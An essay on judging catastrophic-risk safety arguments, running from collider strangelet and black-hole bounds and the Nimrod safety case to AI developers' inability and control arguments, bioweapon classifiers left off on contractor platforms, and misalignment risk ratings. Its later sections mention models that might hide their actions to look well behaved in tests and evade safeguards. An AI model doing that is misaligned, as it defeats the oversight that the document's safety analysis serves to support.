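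Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close this gap by considering rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift among the gas that forms new stars. Each affected star would eventually turn into strange matter in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Assuming that strangelets cause less than half of these, Dar and colleagues calculated that RHIC's chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

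Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each has one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3%, more than a million times the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹. Most mistakes would be harmless, so 0.3% is not the probability of disaster, but it is high enough that nobody should accept the bound without allowing for mistakes.

Other physicists soon found a scenario that the bound didn't cover. A strangelet might last for more than a ten-millionth of a second but decay long before it could end up in a star. One made at RHIC would then have time to stop in the surrounding material and start growing, while those made in space would leave no evidence. Jaffe and colleagues thought this scenario highly contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger, and their case for safety rested mainly on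 theory.

### Kent's criticism of the bounds

Kent, a Cambridge physicist, objected to how both groups had described their results. Dar and colleagues had written that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But if the annual risk were as high as their bound allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven report had described a bound of roughly one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

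Kent suggested multiplying each bound by the number of people who would die. Over RHIC's planned ten years, Dar and colleagues' bound came to 2 × 10⁻⁸:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 billion people = 120 expected deaths

The most cautious bound in the revised Brookhaven report, one in 100,000, allows for up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But regulators routinely weigh small risks by the number of people exposed, and it is hard to see why they should not do the same when everyone is exposed.

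The figure of 120 deaths comes from a bound on the risk, not an estimate of it, and Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero. He also accepted that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments convincing. He objected that the authors had presented the bounds as sufficient reassurance on their own.

The Brookhaven authors withdrew the reassuring phrases after Kent criticised them, and wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. But in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory had never sought new approval for the experiment based on the revised version.

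Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone did the calculations, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part. Experts' interests were hard to separate at RHIC. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay there could have benefited CERN, the rival laboratory where Dar and colleagues worked. They called RHIC safe anyway, which is somewhat reassuring, but CERN was also planning its own heavy-ion collisions, so they may have had a stake in finding such collisions safe.

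### The survivorship flaw

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. Only survivors can look at the record, so they would find the Earth intact even if vacuum decay typically destroyed a region of space every 10,000 years. The Earth's survival therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence that vacuum decay is rare, just as a long peace is almost no evidence that a war that would kill everybody is unlikely.

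The flaw did not affect all the evidence equally. We would still be here if strangelets were destroying stars in other galaxies, so Dar and colleagues' supernova evidence largely escapes the problem. The evidence against vacuum decay does not, because the bubble would expand at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it reached them. The flaw therefore undermined the bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶, the smallest in the debate.

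Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a replacement based on the Earth's age. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet. They argued that if disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. From this they concluded that such disasters strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. They took natural collisions to be at least a thousand times as likely as RHIC to cause one, so they put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

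Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this reasoning contained "a fundamental error". An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first four billion years as one that formed early, so the date the Earth formed is no evidence of the rate. Kent was right about asteroids and most of the other dangers. His objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would also destroy places where planets had yet to form, and the longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the Earth's age mainly for that case. Kent also noted that on Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious assumptions the factor of a thousand falls to ten.

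Garisto (2020) shows in *How to Select Observers* that corrections of this kind depend heavily on what one assumes about how an observer comes to be in one world rather than another. So the repair replaced a simple but flawed argument with a more complicated one that experts dispute. The theoretical case against strangelets, which the Brookhaven authors had always considered stronger, didn't depend on either argument.

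### Objections to the formula

If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in it could mean that the true risk is much higher, but not much lower, because the estimate is already close to zero. The objection that uncertainty works in both directions is fair for a reported risk of 40%, where the true risk could be well above or below the estimate.

A more serious worry is that the formula might forbid harmless acts. Nobody can show with complete certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so perhaps nobody should drop one. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, and that *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. This answers the pencil objection, but somebody still has to judge which mechanisms are plausible, and the formula doesn't help with that. *Big Bang, Low Bar*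 (2023) considers a similar worry, that taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost anything if the claimed disaster were big enough. It answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, which is a good answer for AI but not for colliders.

The hardest number to supply is P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that we have "very little idea" what it should be for a collider. Yet the result depends heavily on it. The table keeps the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand:

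| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

One way to estimate the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is to ask what you would believe if you had never seen the argument. A misplaced decimal point in Dar and colleagues' paper would have left readers with whatever they thought before, including all the theoretical reasons for doubting the danger, because the error would not have made strangelets any more likely to exist.

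Ord and colleagues give that point too little weight when they discuss the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the much more powerful machine that CERN was about to start in 2008. If people would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it "overly bold" to assume it was that low without a substantive argument. They were right to want that argument in writing, but many physicists could have supplied one, and the calculation is poor evidence that the LHC was dangerous.

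The remaining objection is that people make these numbers up. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to "manufactured probabilities" and argues that anyone who gives an implausible claim a substantial probability should support it with extensive argument. Safety engineers have tried to calculate how confident they should be in an argument, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of the proposed methods would give trustworthy results. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that risk managers usually have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

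Both sides have a point, and I think the formula is most useful for working out how reliable the argument would have to be, which doesn't require inventing a failure rate. Someone who would put the danger at one in a thousand without the argument can't get down to one in a billion unless the argument has less than one chance in a million of being wrong. Hardly any argument about a new situation has earned that much trust. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. The physics may imply a figure that low, but nobody can be that sure of having got the physics right.

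Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also applies to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one in a billion becomes about one in ten million, still a hundred times the reported figure.

### Three arguments about black holes

A second argument can catch what the first one misses. Suppose two arguments for safety each fail once in 100 times. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000:

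0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a tenth of each argument's failures come from an assumption they share, so that when it is false they both fail. Shared failures happen once in 1,000 times, and each argument has a further 0.9% chance of failing on its own:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011

Both arguments now fail together about once in 900 cases. The second argument has lost most of its benefit, even though 90% of the failures are still separate. A third argument that shares the assumption would only bring the figure to about once in 1,000, so testing the assumption would then be better than writing a fourth argument.

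The LHC's safety case is a good place to look for shared assumptions. Jaffe and colleagues dismissed black holes at RHIC because gravity is far too weak at that scale. Soon afterwards, physicists realised that if space has extra dimensions, gravity might be much stronger at very short distances, so the LHC might make microscopic black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave three arguments that these would be harmless.

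The first argument is that the black holes would evaporate. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off radiation, and several different derivations support it. Quantum mechanics also implies that a heavy object will decay into lighter ones unless some conservation law prevents it, and no such law would protect these black holes. They should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

If the black holes didn't evaporate, a second argument would apply. Most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. Cosmic rays would make the same black holes in nature, and the Earth or the Sun would stop the charged ones. Both have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless.

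That leaves black holes that lose their charge but don't evaporate, which could pass straight through the Earth when cosmic rays make them. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast such a black hole would grow if it were trapped. The rate depends on the distance at which extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the solar system will last. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop them, but astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies at any distance. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in stars.

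The first two arguments rest on similar quantum principles, which probably helps here, although a shared assumption would normally be a weakness. The danger would survive both arguments only if quantum theory were wrong about evaporation but right about the loss of charge, and Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which that happens. If the shared principles failed altogether, the black holes would keep their charge and the second argument would still hold. When two arguments share an assumption, one therefore has to ask what would follow if it were false.

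Two safety arguments can also share an error because they share an author. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official review, reached the same conclusion as Giddings and Mangano, but Mangano was an author of both papers. The review did include one new source of evidence, measurements at RHIC that fitted simple models of how particles form in such collisions. Under those models, strangelets are very unlikely to form. Kent had warned that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments were not fully independent, because interpreting the cosmic-ray evidence also requires theory. The new measurements tested some of that theory directly.

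### Replication, opposing teams and a list of defeaters

The simplest check is to have someone else repeat the work. Simple errors can go unnoticed for years, even in a paper about other people's errors. Kent's paper on the bounds misstated one of them by a factor of two for more than a decade, until a reader, Eric Johnson, queried the figure and Kent corrected it in 2015. The mistake did not affect Kent's argument.

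Repeating a calculation can reveal mistakes in it, but won't reveal a bad model if the second team uses the same one, so Ord and colleagues also recommend reaching the answer from different models and theories. They suggest testing an argument on smaller, more common events when it makes predictions about them. This kind of testing is why we can trust some very small probabilities, such as the odds of winning a lottery, where people have watched the same mechanism work many times.

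Opposing teams help reduce bias. One team makes the best assessment it can, while the other tries to show that the danger is real. Kent proposed something similar in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, where he called even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the Earth is at stake. The second team needs enough time and access to check the assessment properly, and should get credit for finding a flaw. Otherwise, its failure to find one is little evidence that the assessment is sound.

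Either group can also write down every way it can think of in which the argument might fail. Safety engineers call these *defeaters*. A list for Dar and colleagues' supernova argument might have looked like this:

| How the argument could fail | What physicists could say at the time |
|---|---|
| Strangelets stop growing at about the Earth's mass, so stars survive | Nature's constants would have to match to about one part in 10⁴⁹ |
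| Stars change too slowly to look like supernovae | The changing stars would outshine the normal ones, though in the worst case the bound is 100 times weaker |
| Cosmic rays contain fewer heavy nuclei than assumed | Nobody had measured this at the right energies, but the trend at lower energies was reassuring |
| Strangelets decay before they can end up in a star | No observation excluded it, though theory made it unlikely |

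A reader could have seen from the last row where the argument depended on theory, without following 30 steps of astrophysics. But a list includes only what someone has thought of, and nobody had listed survivorship until 2005.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded within minutes, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a pipe at about 400°C. The plane's design had made this possible for decades, but the safety case the air force received in 2005 missed this danger.

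Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after investigating for the government. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes his finding that the safety case took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce and was "riddled with errors". The people working on it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave added that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. The planes were also getting older and flying more often in war zones, so their past record was weak evidence that they would stay safe.

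Nearly everyone expected the safety case to conclude that the plane was safe, so it would probably have reached that conclusion whether or not it was true. Its likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and the air force learned almost nothing from it.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this is a problem with safety cases in general. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among her criticisms. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may not notice evidence that it isn't. She has also suggested that regulators who review the safety case fall into the same bias. Ladkin (2014), replying on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the people who certify civilian aircraft don't suffer badly from it if it is such a serious problem. Part of the answer may be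 that airliners fly so often that mistakes soon show up.

Specialists who defend safety cases take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find it credible, though they reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

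Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he believed that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would start by looking for danger, and making them short enough for people to read. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name might not have changed much. The Nimrod team needed someone whose job was to find a way for the plane to catch fire, and who could delay the safety case until the others had answered.

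## How AI developers have ruled pathways out since 2025

AI developers often have to judge a model that is only weeks old, whereas the Nimrod's safety team could at least point to 30 years of flights. Until about 2025, developers could usually argue that their models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. Much of that argument no longer holds because models have become more capable.

### Inability arguments and stand-in tasks

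An *inability argument* is a safety case based on the claim that an AI system cannot cause the harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual steps. A *red team*, a group of experts who play the attacker, lists the ways that people or the AI system itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained the system. For each strategy, the red team designs stand-in tasks that any system capable of the whole strategy should be able to do. The developer trains the system on those tasks to bring out whatever ability it has, then tests it. If the system still fails, the developer concludes that it can't carry out the strategy.

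Stand-in tasks let people test for a dangerous ability without doing anything dangerous. For example, a tester can ask a model to plan a week of harmless laboratory work. A model that can't do this won't be able to guide a secret laboratory project for a year, an ability nobody can test directly before every release.

The argument also assumes that the training brings out the model's full ability, that the model does not become more capable while people are using it, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies. Clymer and colleagues expected the last assumption to be hard to justify, because users can connect a model to software that the red team never tried. A model's failure at the stand-in task also proves little if an attacker can reach the goal without doing that task.

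In November 2024, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a template that applies this method to hacking. The developer starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, divides the risk into specific pathways, and chooses stand-in tasks for each one. The developer then explains how testers should run the tasks and adds the results. A reviewer who disagrees can point to the step that fails. Anthropic probably could not have completed the template for Claude Mythos Preview because of that model's hacking record.

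Failing an easy task is strong evidence that a model is safe, but passing it is very weak evidence of danger. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A dangerous model would pass the task 99% of the time, and a harmless model of the same generation would pass 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.5%. Suppose that a few years later, harmless models pass 95% of the time. If a new model passes, an analyst who again starts at 30% should raise the estimate only to 31%. The developer can no longer cite a failure as evidence of safety and has learned little about the danger, so it needs a harder task or a different argument.

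Clymer and colleagues predicted that after inability arguments, developers would turn to *control*, the claim that safeguards stop a capable system from doing harm, and then to *trustworthiness*, the claim that a capable system would not do harm even if it could. Eventually, developers would rely on trusted AI advisers to judge whether other systems were safe. Anthropic's decisions since 2025 have roughly followed this order.

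### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a new model fell well short of certain dangerous abilities. If the company could not, it had to act as though the model had them. RAND's extinction study had instead put the burden of proof on showing that a danger existed.

The policy had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It then needed safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop criminals from stealing the model. A model crossed the higher threshold if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic expected to need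 ASL-4 safeguards for that, but had not finished defining them.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model crossed the lower threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. In one trial, small groups of people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic judged this result too close to its level of concern to dismiss, though it did rule out the model crossing the higher threshold.

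This was a sensible way to handle a test that no longer gave clear results. If Opus 4 was harmless, the precaution would waste some of Anthropic's computing power and annoy biologists whose questions it blocked, which is much less harmful than helping someone start an epidemic.

The same policy used software jobs as a stand-in for AI research. Anthropic would consider its two thresholds for automating AI research ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software jobs that take a person two to eight hours. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 still could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August, the company's most concrete tests of this kind "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to a passage quoted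 in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic has since tried harder tests. In one, models must find the causes of problems that its staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. Anthropic thinks a model scoring about 85% could fully replace its research staff. Its best internal model, known only as Model 2, scored 62.8%. This is again an inability argument, but the gap is no longer large, and the argument relies on the company's guess about what 85% would mean.

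### From passing tests to making "a strong argument"

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic explained that it could not yet specify which tests would settle the question or which safeguards would be enough. It conceded that developers might have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models and safeguards together.

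An argument about overall risk can include things that a pass mark leaves out, such as how many people would attempt an attack. It also gives the developer more discretion. The August 2026 report's estimate for novel biological weapons, as described by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, shows how much depends on judgement. Anthropic put the chance that any one well-resourced group or state attempts such a weapon at 1–10%. It gave each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and put the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the three lowest figures, and then the three highest, gives the range for a single group:

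0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 in 500

For ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches Mowshowitz's figures for the total.

Mowshowitz thinks several of these inputs are too low. By Anthropic's account, someone has probably already made an attempt, and dangerous organisms have escaped by accident before. The chance of success should also depend on how much AI helps, so an estimate for today's models will go out of date. Long chains of probabilities usually draw these objections, but this one has only three steps.

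Even if the inputs are right, the top of the range is high. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. A 1-in-50 chance of a pandemic ten times as damaging as COVID-19 has the same expected damage as a 1-in-5 chance of one equally damaging. Much of that danger would exist without AI, and Anthropic describes the biological risk from its models as low but not negligible. But it doesn't put a number on "low", so readers can't tell how much added risk the company is accepting.

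### The verdict on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's September 2026 model is available to the public as Claude Fable 5.1 and, with fewer safeguards, to approved users only as Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known chemical and biological weapons. The company judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons. In June, it had called the same judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models.

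The stand-in tasks for known weapons can no longer rule out the danger. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a virology test that includes images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It did badly on a test of getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use, but that result is weak evidence of safety because the scoring can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not. Anthropic plans to drop this last test.

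For novel weapons, Anthropic relied heavily on expert opinion. Specialists worked with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers found that it rarely offered new ideas, was too optimistic about its plans, and got some numbers wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew enough to challenge its advice caught more of its mistakes.

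In another, less reassuring exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of them on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

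Five teams are too few to settle much, and planning how to defend crops is far from making a weapon. But the novel-weapons threshold depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts, and here people without that expertise nearly matched those who had it. Anthropic agreed that they had largely overcome the gap in this scenario. The evidence supports Anthropic's uncertainty at least as well as it supports its conclusion.

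In an independent review of the public evidence, MCNAIR notes that the verdict depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. Such tests are hard to repeat for every model, and Anthropic had a new model to judge two months after the September verdict.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allowed it to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The public release therefore rests on a control argument, because it would be safe only if those safeguards worked and were switched on.

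### 133 million exchanges without filters

Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging.

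Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could have stopped even an amateur attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job testing its models for dangerous answers. In August 2026 it raised its assessment of what the biological risk had been in February from "very low" to "low".

The February assessment could have been wrong even if it was right about the models and the quality of the filters. It assumed that anyone outside the company who used a dangerous model would have to go through the filters, but Anthropic "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Clymer and colleagues would call this a deployment assumption, and they advise developers to justify such assumptions before arguing about how a model behaves. Anthropic could have found the mistake by listing every way to reach a model and sending a harmless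 test message through each one, but not by testing the filters more.

The lack of alerts was not evidence of safety, because the system would have recorded none even if someone had been misusing the model. Anthropic therefore had to search the original conversations, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 transcripts from elsewhere and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

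This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but an attacker hired as a red-teamer would have been in the group that staff only sampled. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 30 transcripts still allows for a problem in up to 10% of that group, or nearly 40 transcripts. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more worried that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". One had already occurred on the same platforms, where a few contractors used a stolen access key to reach several models, including Mythos Preview.

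Anthropic also raised its rating for *misalignment* risk, the risk that its models themselves act harmfully, from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating, but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less sure of them. Ord and colleagues had recommended allowing in this way for the chance that an argument is wrong.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several kinds of argument about misalignment. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. According to Mowshowitz, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false. The second and third claims both depend on the first, because a model that could hide its actions might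 look well behaved in tests and also evade the safeguards.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also has two levels. A model reaches "High" for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. "Critical" covers much more dangerous abilities, such as helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and calls for safeguards during development.

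OpenAI has often taken precautions before it had proof that a model was dangerous. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. It made a similar decision about GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability in February 2026. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. Inability arguments were therefore also failing at Critical, the level above High. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

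Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them, so that it examines a model more closely before the model becomes dangerous. In August 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. That November it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical levels. The model sometimes gave useful information about such weapons, but generally not enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. So Google DeepMind was still making an inability argument about biology months after Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped relying on one. The companies' thresholds refer to different attackers, so this difference doesn't show that Google DeepMind's model was safer.

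Alert thresholds may also reduce a bias in developers' verdicts. gentic.news argues that when it is hard to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, companies tend to conclude that it has not, and suggests intermediate warning levels. A developer can act on a warning without first deciding whether its model could help destroy a city.

### Developers as their own judges

Developers choose the tests, run most of them and decide what the results mean, and they lose money if they conclude that a model is too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's February report argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR had better access than most outsiders. Its evidence included a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of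 "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was low may have been correct despite its poor support, since METR's later tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with it. But the review shows that a company can publish a long, detailed safety argument with weaknesses it should have caught itself.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The trust did not request one for the August report, but Anthropic asked a Claude model to review the section on misalignment. Claude declared its conflict of interest, then found one passage "more reassuring than the full record supports" and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. Still, Clymer and colleagues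 put AI advisers last because a developer first has to show that the adviser is trustworthy, which is part of what the August report was meant to establish.

Anthropic can fairly reply that outsiders know about many of its mistakes only because it published them. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but came to value them for this reason. A company that doesn't run such checks will find fewer mistakes to report.

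### Moving the threshold

Anthropic has changed the wording of its higher weapons threshold twice since it introduced it:

| In force from | What a model must be able to do to cross it |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states |
| February 2026 | Significantly help attackers, such as teams with expert support, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
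| May 2026 | Do the work of the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to novel weapons |

Anthropic introduced the third version on 26 May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". In June it released Mythos 5, which it judged below the new threshold. But it also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the February wording. Mythos 5 might therefore have crossed the February threshold.

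The change seems to have had little effect on the filters, since Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 expanded biology safeguards anyway. It may matter more for protection against theft. In February, Anthropic recommended that developers protect models that cross this threshold even from well-resourced thieves. Mowshowitz noted that in August the company's security measures still did not aim to stop hackers working for national governments.

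Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help. He also thinks companies should honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because they will be tempted to find excuses when hurrying to release a model. He would allow changes backed by good evidence, but wants a much higher bar when a decision is pending.

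Anthropic replies that its policy is a "living document" that has to change as it learns more. This is reasonable, since a company that could never correct a badly worded threshold would be reluctant to set a strict one. But a company can revise its wording for future models and still judge the current model by the old wording. If it published its assessments under both wordings, readers could see whether the model had changed or only the threshold.

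### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what would exist without it. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects almost no one.

Anthropic used a related argument when it rewrote its policy in February. It had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, but now argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say so publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind has also described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society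 only if others adopt them.

But every developer can make this argument about every release. Suppose AI creates a 1% annual chance of some catastrophe, and each new model raises that chance by a tenth of its current level. The first developer can truthfully report that it added only a tenth of a percentage point. After ten releases the annual chance is 2.6%, and after 25 it is nearly 11%.

A marginal estimate can also leave out how rivals respond. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's progress pressures OpenAI in particular to move faster, and that its successes attract investment to the whole field. If so, Anthropic contributes to the danger from rivals' models and should not treat all of that danger as background risk.

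The August 2026 report gives both the total risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk, which partly answers the criticism. But even an honest total covers only one company. Anthropic's own policy suggests that outside bodies should decide which developers have to make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough. It also urges countries to agree on standards of evidence, so that developers don't compete by moving to where standards are lowest.

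## Deciding when to retire a pathway and when to reopen it

If outside bodies are to judge developers' safety arguments, as Anthropic suggests, they will have to decide how small a risk must be before people can stop guarding against it. Kent wrote in 2003 that nobody seemed to have examined this question seriously for experiments that might destroy the Earth. Regulators of power stations and aircraft have had answers for decades, but those answers don't carry over easily.

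### A fixed limit on probability

Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". A risk in between is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, according to *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. In aviation, the limit depends on how bad the failure would be. European rules for one class of vertical take-off aircraft allow a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours but a catastrophic one only once in a billion, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

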